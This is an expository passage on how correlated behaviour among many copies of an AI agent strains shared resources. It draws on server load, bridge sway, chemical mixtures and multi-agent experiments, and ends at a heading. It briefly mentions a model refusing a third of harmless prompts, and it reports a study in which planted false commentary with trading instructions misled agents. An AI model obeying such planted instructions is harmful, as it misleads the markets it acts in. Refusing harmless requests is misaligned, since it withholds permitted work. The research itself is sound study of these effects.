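The reservoir can absorb a variation of 100,000 litres a day because it holds 500 days' worth of water from the streams. A server can absorb much less variation. Suppose 400,000 copies use the public database, and each sends requests at random moments, averaging one every ten seconds. The server receives an average of 40,000 requests a second and can answer 50,000.

If the copies are independent, the load has a standard deviation of about 190 requests a second, so it almost never reaches 50,000. If each pair of copies has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation is about 12,000. If the load also roughly follows a normal distribution, the server is overloaded about a fifth of the time, even though the average load is the same.

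This is a threshold effect. For a load *T* and a capacity *K*, the queue grows each second by

max(*T* − *K*, 0)

Requests start to queue only when they exceed a system's capacity, and from then on every extra request has to wait. The request that first exceeds capacity is no larger than the ones before it, and its sender can't know that it did so.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how often the server is overloaded. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which all the agents share one outcome with probability *ρ* and otherwise act independently. If *ρ* is 0.01, the copies act independently in 99 seconds out of 100 and cause no overload. In the remaining second they all do the same thing, which one time in ten is to send a request. The server is then overloaded in only one second in a thousand, but in that second it receives 400,000 requests,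 eight times what it can answer. The correlation between any two copies is 0.01 here too.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved more generally that the average correlation between pairs of models can't determine how often all of them fail together. In one test, all 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

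Sometimes nobody knows where the threshold is until a crowd exceeds it. London's Millennium Bridge swayed alarmingly on its opening day in 2000. In *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argue that people walking out of step were enough to start the swaying, contrary to the popular explanation that they fell into step. On a still bridge, the sideways pushes of two people with opposite steps cancel. If the bridge moves slightly to the left, one person's leg becomes more upright and the other's leans more, so the pushes no longer cancel, and the difference pushes the bridge further left.

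Each walker therefore removes a little of the bridge's damping, the friction that makes swaying die away. If the empty bridge has damping *c* and the average walker removes *d*, the damping that remains is *c* − *Nd*. It reaches zero at

*N* = *c*/*d*

A small sway dies out below a critical number of walkers and grows exponentially above it. Belykh and colleagues report that when the crowd on the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Portugal doubled from 73 people to 145, the peak sideways acceleration rose about sixfold, from 0.2 to 1.2 metres per second squared.

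The bridge shows why it is risky to assume that small effects are independent. Once the bridge moves, the walkers' sideways pushes share a bias, even if no walker copies another. An engineer who had measured only one walker on a firm floor, where the pushes average to zero, would expect a crowd's pushes to cancel. Software that resends failed requests can have a similar effect on an overloaded server.

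### Saturation

Other harms level off as the total grows. If each of *N* agents has an independent chance *p* of causing some accident, the probability that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 0.1%, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier for a thousand agents. A second thousand adds 23 percentage points, and a third adds fewer than nine. The simple bound *N* × *ε* would give 300% for all three thousand, which is a valid upper bound but too loose to use as a forecast.

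Saturation also makes a harm hard to prevent by modestly cutting the number of agents. Going from 5,000 such agents to 2,500 lowers the probability of an accident only from 99.3% to 92%. An experimenter who removed half the agents and saw so small a drop might wrongly conclude that the agents had little to do with the accident.

### Eight chemicals with no visible effect

Many chemicals combine both patterns, with an effect that rises slowly at low doses, then steeply, and levels off near a maximum. Toxicologists test a chemical at several concentrations and record the highest one at which they can't detect an effect, called the no observed effect concentration. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested whether eight chemicals, each below that level, would have an effect together.

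All eight chemicals weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen. They included bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. The researchers used yeast engineered to produce a measurable signal in response to oestrogens. They tested each chemical alone, then mixed them in amounts adjusted for potency so that no single chemical would account for most of the result. With each chemical at half its no-observed-effect concentration, the mixture produced up to 40% of the maximum response.

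Silva and colleagues also compared methods of predicting the result. One model, independent action, assumes that the chemicals work in unrelated ways and combines their effects like the accident probabilities above:

*E* = 1 − (1 − *E*₁)(1 − *E*₂)…(1 − *E*₈)

If every individual effect is zero, the combined effect is zero too, however many chemicals there are.

The other model, concentration addition, treats the chemicals as different dilutions of one substance. It adds up the doses first and works out the effect afterwards. Let *cᵢ* be the concentration of chemical *i* in the mixture, and *ECᵢ* the concentration at which it would produce a given effect by itself. The mixture produces that effect when

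*c*₁/*EC*₁ + *c*₂/*EC*₂ + … + *c*₈/*EC*₈ = 1

Eight chemicals, each at an eighth of the concentration it would need alone, are then enough.

A made-up example shows how far apart the two predictions can be. Suppose every chemical has the same effect curve, *c*²/(1 + *c*²), where a dose of 1 gives half the maximum effect, and each is present at a dose of 0.05:

| Number of chemicals | Independent action | Concentration addition |
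|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 8 | 2% | 14% |
| 16 | 4% | 39% |
| 32 | 8% | 72% |
| 64 | 15% | 91% |

In the experiment, concentration addition agreed very well with the measurements. Independent action and adding up the individual effects both clearly underestimated the response, because both start from effects that are too small to see. Doses add up even when the effect of each one is undetectable.

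Brian and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish*, found that the effect seen in yeast also occurs in a live animal, the minnow. Five oestrogenic chemicals, each at a concentration that had no effect alone, together produced more than 50% of the maximum response.

Concentration addition fits well when copies of one model use one resource, because their requests are interchangeable. An engineer can therefore use a single program to test the combined load of all the copies. A program that sent 100,000 requests a second to a test server would reveal an overload that no single normal copy would cause. But the engineer would have to know how many copies to imitate, and the test wouldn't work for agents that contribute different things, such as the two coordinates of the asteroid laser.

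### The mixture assessment factor

European chemicals law has a gap much like that of a per-agent limit. REACH, the EU's main regulation on industrial chemicals, mostly assesses substances one at a time. For each, the assessor calculates a risk quotient by dividing the exposure of people or wildlife by the level considered safe. A quotient of up to 1 is acceptable, but five substances that each have a quotient of 1 could add up to five times the safe level.

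The mixture assessment factor, also called the mixture allocation factor, would tighten each limit to leave room for the other substances. Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues (2025), in *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial*, describe the aim as keeping the sum of the quotients at or below 1. With a factor of *F*, the condition for each substance becomes

exposure / safe level ≤ 1/*F*

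If *F* equals the number of substances, the sum can't exceed 1. In practice a smaller factor may be enough, because many substances are well below their limits. Suppose five have quotients of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, a total of 1.6. A factor of 5 would require cutting only the first two, to 0.2 each, which would lower the total to 0.6.

The same factor fails if enough substances use their full share. Twenty substances with quotients of 0.2 would each comply with a factor of 5, but their quotients would add up to 4. At the reservoir, dividing the original allowance by 5 is enough for a million copies, but ten million would require dividing it by 50. Stakeholders have discussed factors from 5 to 100 for chemicals. Backhaus and colleagues suggest starting with 5 and revising it as evidence comes in and the chemicals on the market change.

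A fixed factor is crude, and its proponents defend it mainly on practical grounds. Without one, regulators would have to study the mixtures containing each of tens of thousands of chemicals, and manufacturers often don't know what else people are exposed to. Unidentified chemicals may account for more than 90% of the toxic effects that researchers measure in samples of water, blood and tissue.

Critics doubt that the problem is large enough to justify such a rule. Herzler and colleagues (2021), in *The "EU chemicals strategy for sustainability" questions regulatory toxicology*, accept that the effects of chemicals with related mechanisms can add up in the laboratory. But they object that many of the studies use unvalidated tests or assume additivity, and they knew of no report showing that chance mixtures cause harm of wider relevance when every chemical is below its legal limit.

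In reply to the critics, Backhaus and colleagues cite a study in which phthalates and pesticides together caused malformations in animals at doses well below each chemical's no-effect level, even though the chemicals worked by different mechanisms. They also cite an assessment of declining sperm quality, where combined exposures exceeded the acceptable total by factors of 5 to 100. The animal study is the better reply, because the sperm assessment assumes additivity, which the critics question. Neither shows how often ordinary exposures cause harm, but the experiments make it hard to defend the claim that a mixture must be safe because each ingredient is.

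The European Commission had planned to introduce the factor in a revision of REACH, but the proposal has stalled politically. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Roswall told members of the European Parliament that there would be no revision proposal. SCI's *EU REACH regulation* reports that the German chemical industry association welcomed the decision and said companies needed less bureaucracy.

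In August 2026 the European Commission's *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (2026) publicised the scientists' case, but noted that no major changes to REACH were likely soon. In September, Lorusso and Palermo's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (2026) confirmed that EU law doesn't require the factor. The Commission could still amend the technical annexes of REACH through a committee procedure, but it hadn't said whether the changes would include the factor.

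### From a limit to a total

Choosing a safe limit for AI copies takes at least as much information as choosing the factor for chemicals. Suppose the developer in the server example limits each copy to one request in any second and an average of one every ten seconds. The owner of the database wants the average load plus three standard deviations to stay within the capacity *K*:

*Nm* + 3*σ*√(*N*(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)) ≤ *K*

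Here *m* is the average number of requests per copy per second, 0.1, and *σ* is 0.3. With *K* at 50,000, the number of copies the server can take depends on their correlation:

| Correlation *ρ* | Largest number of copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 494,000 |
| 0.01 | about 263,000 |
| 0.1 | about 130,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 |

The limit on each copy is the same in every row. The last row matches the bound *N* × *ε*, where *ε* is one request a second. This bound holds however correlated the copies' actions are and whatever the cause, but a server sized to it has nine-tenths of its capacity unused on average.

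The higher figures also depend on knowing the average behaviour precisely. If 494,000 independent copies sent 5% more requests than the developer had measured, the average load would be nearly 52,000 requests a second and the server would be overloaded almost constantly.

The shape of the harm curve matters just as much. A reservoir responds to the total drawn over months, so one afternoon of heavy use has little effect, and the main thing to get right is the bias that the instances share. But if a server fails within seconds of being overloaded, a brief coincidence of requests from many instances is enough to cause the failure.

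Different parties usually hold these facts. A developer can estimate the bias by testing copies and can count its own instances, but not those of its competitors. The database's owner knows the capacity and sees the total load, but may not know which requests come from the same model. Measuring the correlation requires observing many copies in the same situations.

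## How alike the copies of a model act

Researchers have only recently begun to put copies of a model in the same situation and compare what they do. The groups are small, from two to about fifty agents, and the tasks are artificial. The results still give some idea of how alike the copies act and what makes them more or less alike.

### Naming a city

The simplest test is to ask a model the same question repeatedly. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a colour. One version of each question required only a valid answer. Another offered a reward for giving the same answer as a second participant, and another offered a reward for giving a different one. Each model answered each version 50 times, in separate sessions with no shared memory.

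The researchers measured the agreement rate, which is the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer. If a share *pᵣ* of the respondents gives answer *r*, it is roughly

agreement = Σ *pᵣ*²

Four equally popular answers, for example, give an agreement rate of 25%.

| Who answers | No reward | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
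| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of a model are very good at coordinating on the same choice but much worse at making different ones. The last column matters most for a crowded server, where agents do best by spreading out. Rewarding the copies for differing reduced their agreement from 58% to 27%, but two people made the same choice only 4% of the time. Models varied widely under this reward, from 11% agreement between copies of DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, whose copies agreed at least as often as when nothing was at stake.

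The models' written reasoning usually contained the right strategy, which was to choose something obscure. But two copies that look for an obscure city in the same way can easily arrive at the same one. Two agents that use the same procedure on the same input, with no randomness, will always make the same choice.

Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to get copies of a model to give different answers. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy lowered agreement by only two percentage points. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, helped more, though people still did better. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement fell to 12%, so the copies can vary their answers more than they do by default.

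Copies of a model can agree often without their answers being correlated. If a model names Tokyo every time, all its copies agree, but their answer doesn't vary from day to day, so it affects a total as a shared bias would. The answers are correlated when the copies' most common answer changes with the situation.

Copies can also diverge over a longer task. In one trading experiment in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), eight agents running on Kimi K3 finished with results from a 15.7% loss to a 25% gain. But in another, eight agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 received the same prompt, and none ever staked anything.

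### Different models in the same market

Agents in a population may run on different models, so it also matters how alike those models are. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' opinions.

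All competent traders should buy when the price is too low, so the researchers separated that part of each decision from the rest:

*a* = *λG* + *r*

Here *a* is the size of the trade, *G* is the gap between the true value and the price, *λ* is how strongly the model responds to the gap, and *r* is the rest of the trade. If the price is $100 and the value is $120, *λG* is the buying that the $20 gap explains. Ross and colleagues estimated *λ* for each model and then calculated the correlation between the two models' *r* in each of the 21 pairs.

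The correlation rose with the models' capability. In a regression, a pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning and whether both models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation between pairs. The score was a strong predictor, but sharing a company wasn't a significant one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites two earlier studies, both from 2025, in which more capable models made more strongly correlated errors. However, the regression covered only seven models, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the statistical significance is probably overstated.

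For a single model, *r* had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over ever more models would lower this to 0.010 and no further. The ratio of the two figures implies a correlation of about 0.48. By the formula for the effective number of decision-makers, a population of such models counts as about two independent traders, however large it is. (The researchers averaged five answers per scenario before comparing models. That removes some of each model's private variation and so raises the correlation, but it doesn't change the floor of 0.010.)

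Ross and colleagues conclude that using more models from more providers would not address the main cause of the correlation. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they compared different models with one another but never a model with its own copies. They therefore can't show what would happen if a mixture of models replaced a million copies of one model. Ballestero and colleagues did make that comparison, and the rate of unwanted matches fell from 27% to 8%.

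In an appendix, Ross and colleagues break *r* down further into three parts, which makes the two results easier to reconcile. One part comes from the model's design and training, and all agents of that model family share it. Another comes from circumstances that affect every agent, such as the news they all read. The rest is private to each agent. Mixing model families makes the first part differ between agents but doesn't change the second.

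### Good and bad information

To study the effect of shared news, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Agents running on the same model traded alongside "noise traders", simple programs that buy and sell at random. The price moved in proportion to the average order.

When the agents had good information, their similarity was useful. The more of the trading they did, the closer the price stayed to the true value. In markets with no noise traders, the price's average error was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The three models ranked in the opposite order on the general test. The price followed the value best with the model that traded most aggressively on the gap between the two, which happened to be the least capable model.

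The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in every round, each with the false claim that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. The error now grew with the agents' share of the trading. When the agents did all the trading, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was neutral, but only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's did so when it was false.

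This was a severe test, because the commentary was unanimous and came with instructions. Human traders who believed it would also have sold. The simulation still illustrates the shared bias *m* from the previous section well. If one trader in a thousand thinks that an asset worth 120 is really worth 96, the price hardly moves. If all thousand think so, the price moves toward 96, and adding another thousand who have read the same commentary doesn't bring it back toward 120. That last claim comes from the formula, since Ross and colleagues changed the agents' share of the market but didn't test how the error depends on population size.

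### A warning that backfired

True information can also do this kind of damage. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, produced a similar failure with sensible advice.

In their game, *N* commuters choose each morning between two identical roads. A road that *n* of them use takes 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes. If a share *p* of the commuters takes one road, the average travel time is

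*T* = *p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)) = 60 + 160(*p* − ½)²

The average trip is shortest, at 60 minutes, when the commuters split evenly, and takes 100 minutes when they all take the same road. If 50 commuters each flipped a coin to choose a road, the average would be 60.8 minutes.

The commuters were 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini. They couldn't communicate, and each saw only its own last five trips and a daily message, which was the same for everyone. The researchers ran the game for 60 rounds with four versions of the message:

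| Daily message | Average travel time | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | many changed roads, in smaller waves |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | stayed close to an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that many others might follow it | 95 minutes | about 96% stayed on one road |

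Even without a message, the agents moved together because similar experiences led them to similar decisions. In one run, 29 agents were on the slower road. All 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, so the next day's split was 48 to 2.

The warning had the more surprising effect. An agent that expects the others to rush to the emptier road has a good reason to avoid it. But nearly all the agents acted as if they reasoned this way, so the rush never came and the road stayed nearly empty. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road took 95 minutes, and any one of the 47 could have switched and arrived in 26. They hardly ever did, even though they made the same slow trip day after day. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to round 100, and in every run the agents remained stuck in this pattern.

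The travel-time formula also makes it possible to separate a shared bias from variation. Let *f* be the share of agents who choose the road that was less crowded the day before. Averaged over many days,

average *T* = 60 + 160[(mean of *f* − ½)² + variance of *f*]

With the plain tip, the mean of *f* was 0.54. The bias added less than half a minute to the average trip, and day-to-day variation added about four minutes. With the warning, the mean fell to 0.04, and the bias alone added about 34 minutes. One extra sentence in the prompt turned a negligible shared bias into a nearly maximal one, though the model's weights were the same. A developer therefore can't measure just once how alike the copies act and treat the result as a fixed property of the model.

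### What people did

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes when they saw the previous day's travel times and 61.8 minutes when they saw the tip and the warning. A group of that size choosing by coin flip would have averaged 62.0 minutes.

About four in five of the people who answered said the message had influenced them moderately or strongly, but in different directions. Some usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and on average they followed it 51% of the time. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days, compared with 11 of 120 people. The difference is large, though the comparison isn't exact, because the people earned a bonus for short trips and played at a different time.

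In a further experiment the researchers mixed people and agents, and gave all of them the tip and the warning:

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 minutes | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 | 57 minutes | 67 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 15 | 44 minutes | 80 minutes | 71 minutes |

In the groups with 10 or 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. This shortened the trip for everyone compared with a group of 20 agents alone, which averaged about 96 minutes, but most of the benefit went to the people. If the agents had been driving real clients to work, clients who relied on an agent would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as people who chose their own route, and the group average of 71 minutes would not have shown the difference.

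### Warning only some of the agents

The same warning helped when only a minority received it. In groups of 20 agents, Ezaki and colleagues gave some the tip with the warning and gave the rest yesterday's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with 5 agents warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15, and 95 with all 20. In groups of 50, the best result came with 12 agents warned.

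The reason is simple arithmetic. About 70% of the agents that see travel times choose the less crowded road, which is too many, and only about 4% of the warned agents do. If a share *x* of the agents receives the warning, the less crowded road attracts half of them when

0.70(1 − *x*) + 0.04*x* = 0.5

This gives an *x* of about 0.3. The real groups varied more from day to day than the equation implies, but it correctly predicts that warning roughly a quarter to a third of the agents works best. Two groups with opposite biases can balance each other, much as the human followers and avoiders did. (The plain tip worked about as well as the best mixture, but someone would have to know in advance that this model responds to it so evenly.)

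The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash less likely to take the emptier road, but the effect was smaller. It added only about three and five minutes to their average trips, respectively, and neither model's agents settled permanently on one road. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before answering reduced its average trip under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. Reasoning had the opposite effect on the newer GPT-6 Luna. At its default reasoning setting, Luna's agents crowded onto one road even with the plain tip, and their trips averaged 92 minutes.

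The wording of the warning also affected the result: one of two alternative phrasings produced an average of 83 minutes instead of 95. Every version of the prompt also asked agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess one another. The tendency to avoid the recommended road seems fairly general, but the near-total jam depends on the model, its settings and the message.

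### The same prompts in different groups

Ezaki and colleagues later ran an experiment that isolates the effect of correlation more cleanly than any other in this area. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) concerns nine agents that each have one computing job and one last chance to submit it. Server A can take six jobs and server B two. A status report still lists A as out of order, but all the agents see a record showing that it is working again. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of completed jobs is

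min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

The nine agents can complete at most eight jobs, which they do when seven send requests to A and two send requests to B. If all nine choose A, they complete six.

Four of the five models tested sent almost every request to server A and completed about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed fewer than five. Nine agents choosing independently, each with a 74% chance of picking A, would have completed an average of 7.4 jobs. Telling two of the models how many agents were competing made no difference on average.

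The agents couldn't see one another's choices, and the nine prompts were identical. Ezaki and colleagues predicted the average number of completed jobs by treating each choice as an independent draw from one set of probabilities, and their prediction was very close to the real results. The copies needed no hidden signal to act alike because they had the same odds, which were near 100% for most of the models.

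The researchers then added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In one condition, all nine members of a group received the same number, and in the other, each member received a different one. Both conditions divided the same 216 prompts into 24 groups, so only the grouping differed.

| Number in the prompt | Jobs completed, GPT-6.1 Sol | Jobs completed, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
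|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same for the whole group | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Different for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Sol's agents sent 160 of the 216 requests to A when the groups shared a number and 158 when they didn't. An engineer who tested the copies one at a time on all these prompts would have found practically no difference between the two conditions. In the terms of the previous section, a copy's average behaviour and variation were nearly the same, and only the correlation had changed, which raised the number of completed jobs from about five to more than seven.

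In another test, Sol chose B in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was 0.7 or higher, and in none of 150 when it was lower. Agents with different numbers therefore split between A and B. If the whole group shared a high number, most of its members could choose B, where only two could succeed.

This method doesn't work for every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A whatever number it saw, GPT-6 Luna's choices hardly changed, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number. Acting alike also isn't always harmful. When only six jobs were waiting, or when the agents had one more round, A could handle the load even though every Haiku agent chose it.

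Two other findings are reasons for a developer to be cautious about relying on one measurement. With identical prompts and no record of A's recovery, the share of Luna's requests that went to A ranged from 27% to 52% in tests run within two weeks of one another. The correlation between agents may also depend on the size of the group. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) models the correlation in a team of *N* communicating agents as *ρ* = *cN*^(−*β*), which falls as the team grows if *β* is above 0. With made-up values of 0.5 for both *c* and *β*, a million agents would have a correlation of only 0.0005 and count as about 2,000 independent ones. There is less reason to expect such a fall among copies that receive the same prompt and never communicate.

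### Is the likeness real?

Some researchers doubt that models are as alike as the usual measurements suggest. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that agreement is excessive only relative to an expected amount. Analysts calculate that amount from a null model, a description of how the models would behave if they were independent. Different null models can lead to opposite conclusions.

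Suppose two AI models each answer 80% of a test's questions correctly. If each had an 80% chance on every question, independently of the other, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. But suppose half the questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and each model independently has a 60% chance on each of the rest. The two models then agree on 76% of the questions, and their results have a correlation of 0.25. The correlation arises because some questions are harder than others, even though the models don't influence each other or share a flaw.

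Jo and colleagues reanalysed two large sets of test results, one covering 72 language models and the other 451. Once they allowed for question difficulty, much of the apparent correlation between models disappeared, and some became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough null model can account for any pattern of agreement.

Jo and colleagues' second experiment shows that an analysis can also underestimate how alike models are when the sample contains only similar ones. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these appeared almost uncorrelated, because the method treated any question that all of them failed as a hard question. The correlation emerged when the researchers added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions. In the larger set of results, models also clustered more by who had built them than by what they were good at, which the researchers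 take as evidence that some monoculture is real.

The criticism applies to the trading study. Ross and colleagues subtracted each model's response to the price gap, but the scenarios also varied in trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Models that all reacted sensibly to these other factors would count as correlated, and more capable models might well react sensibly more consistently. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that *r* can include well-reasoned responses.

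The cause of the agreement often doesn't matter for the cumulative effect, though. In the example of the two kinds of question, a million agents produce no errors on an easy question and about 400,000 on a hard one. The errors come in the same huge batches whether the agents share a flaw or face the same difficulty. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy. Replacing half the agents with a different model can help if the first model has a flaw that the second lacks, but it does little if the question is hard for every model.

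### Is it bad?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, accept that algorithms may become more alike and ask how much harm that would do. They focus on hiring, where the common fear is that if an algorithm ranks someone badly, every firm that uses it will reject that person.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate who comes second at one firm is likely to get the next firm's job, since the winner is no longer available. Sharing an algorithm changes who misses out, but they find no general reason to think that it excludes more people or is more likely to exclude a whole social group.

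Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm loses information. Independent algorithms make different mistakes, so together they gather more information than one algorithm of the same quality and are more likely to find good candidates whom others have overlooked. This isn't an objection to monoculture in general, because a single algorithm could combine the estimates of all the others. In their hiring simulations, such a combination chose the best candidates, separate algorithms did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building the combination may be impractical.

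The loss from acting alike can also be fairly small. Ballestero and colleagues give a theoretical example in which two firms' AI agents can judge applicants by their CVs or their letters, and the two are equally informative. The share of people hired who are highly productive is 73% if the agents look at different documents and 69% if both look at the same one.

The hiring argument doesn't transfer well to roads and servers. Firms that rank candidates identically still have to hire different people, because a candidate who has accepted one job can't take another. But nothing forces commuters off a crowded road or stops nine agents from choosing a server with room for six. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge such cases and give the example of film awards, which could all go to the same actor.

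Their defence of a good shared algorithm applies better here. Suppose the gardeners at the reservoir used a thousand different products instead of one model, with daily allowances ranging from 10 to 100 litres. The products' errors would vary more, but a million households would still draw far more than 20 litres each on average, and the reservoir would run dry. A single model with the right allowance would be safer, even though every copy acted identically.

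## Shared resources and the tragedy of the commons

In the reservoir example, every copy keeps to its allowance and no household asks its agent for more. Real users often want more, because whoever takes more keeps the whole benefit while everyone shares the damage. This is the tragedy of the commons, and it makes overuse harder to prevent than it would be if the only problem were a wrong allowance.

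### Hardin's pasture

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) takes its central example, a pasture open to all herders, from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. In Hardin's account, a herder who adds one cow gains nearly 1 but loses only a fraction of 1, because all the herders share the harm from overgrazing. Every herder therefore keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. The same argument applies to pollution, where people put something into a commons instead of taking something out.

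The essay was mainly about human population growth, and Hardin used the pasture to argue against the freedom to have as many children as one likes. A reader can accept his reasoning about the pasture without accepting that conclusion.

Another of Hardin's examples is closer to the problem of testing one AI at a time. He writes that 150 years earlier, a plainsman could kill a bison, cut out the tongue for dinner and discard the rest without being wasteful in any important sense. With only a few thousand bison left, the same act would be appalling. Hardin concludes that whether an act is wrong depends on "the state of the system", so nobody can judge it from a photograph. An engineer who tests a single copy at the reservoir has the same problem, because the test doesn't show the state of the whole system.

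### How much the herders lose

A simple model shows how the loss grows with the number of users. Suppose *N* users share a resource, user *i* takes *xᵢ*, and *X* is everyone's total. Each unit is worth less as the total rises, so user *i* gains

*xᵢ*(*a* − *bX*)

Let *a* be 100 and *b* be 1. Each cow is worth 100 − *X* dollars when *X* cows share the pasture, because the cows get thinner as the grass runs short. The herd is worth the most, $2,500, when it has 50 cows.

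Suppose a herder who owns five of the 50 cows adds a sixth. Five cows at $50 were worth $250, and six at $49 are worth $294, so the herder gains $44. But the other 45 cows lose a dollar each, which leaves the herders as a group a dollar worse off.

Herders stop adding cows when another one no longer pays its owner, which happens when

*a* − *bX* − *bxᵢ* = 0

If they all keep the same number, each has *a*/(*b*(*N* + 1)) cows. Multiplying out their joint earnings and dividing by the best possible total, *a*²/(4*b*), gives

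4*N*/(*N* + 1)²

Nine herders keep 10 cows each. The 90 cows are worth $10 apiece, or $900 in all, which is 36% of the highest possible total. A hundred herders together earn about 4% of that maximum, and a million would earn about four millionths of it. With a hundred herders, each keeps only about one cow, so an inspector looking for an excessive herd wouldn't find one.

### Incentives and counting

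A shared pasture can be ruined even when no one is selfish. Suppose AI agents manage the herds and all aim to maximize the total value, so none has a reason to take more than its share. If there are nine agents and each knows how many there are, they can keep a total of 50 cows.

If each agent sees only its own cows and assumes it is alone, it will keep 50, the right number for a single agent. Two such agents put 100 cows on the pasture, which makes each cow worthless, so they earn nothing even if both are perfectly unselfish. Nine selfish herders who can see the total still earn 36% of the maximum possible.

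The agents lose less when their count is closer to the true number. If there are *k* times as many agents as each one assumes, together they earn *k*(2 − *k*) times the highest possible total. That is 75% of the maximum when there are 1.5 times as many agents as they assume, and zero when there are twice as many.

These two problems need different remedies, though people often treat them as one. Agents with a common aim only need to learn how many of them there are, or how much the others are taking. That information wouldn't help the selfish herders, because the model assumes they already have it. They need a reason to take less, such as a fee or a fine for each extra cow.

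AI agents can overuse a shared resource because they miscount their combined use or because their users' interests conflict. Miscounting is the more likely cause when one company runs many copies for its own purposes. When the copies work for different households, each has a user who would like more water, and the copies' identical weights don't give those users a common interest.

### What a cap on each user does

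A cap per user can restrain both the selfish herders and the agents that can't count. Suppose nobody may keep more than five cows. The table gives the herders' joint earnings as a share of the best possible total:

| Number of herders | Selfish, no cap | Selfish, cap of five | Unselfish but each assumes it is alone, cap of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
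| 15 | 23% | 75% | 75% |
| 19 | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 100 | 4% | 4% | 0% |

The cap of five cows each is exactly right for ten herders and a little too strict for five. In general, a cap of *c* keeps the total within what the resource can bear only while *Nc* is no more than that level, here 50 cows. With 15 herders, the cap still helps a good deal. With 19, it changes nothing for the selfish herders, who would choose five cows each anyway, and with more than 19 they want fewer than it allows. The cap does restrain the agents that can't count, which would still like 50 cows each, but 20 of them are enough to make the herd worthless.

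As with the reservoir allowance, the developer would have to keep lowering each agent's cap as the number of agents grows. A limit of 50 cows on the whole pasture would not need to change when new herders arrive, but someone would have to enforce it.

### Commons that people govern well

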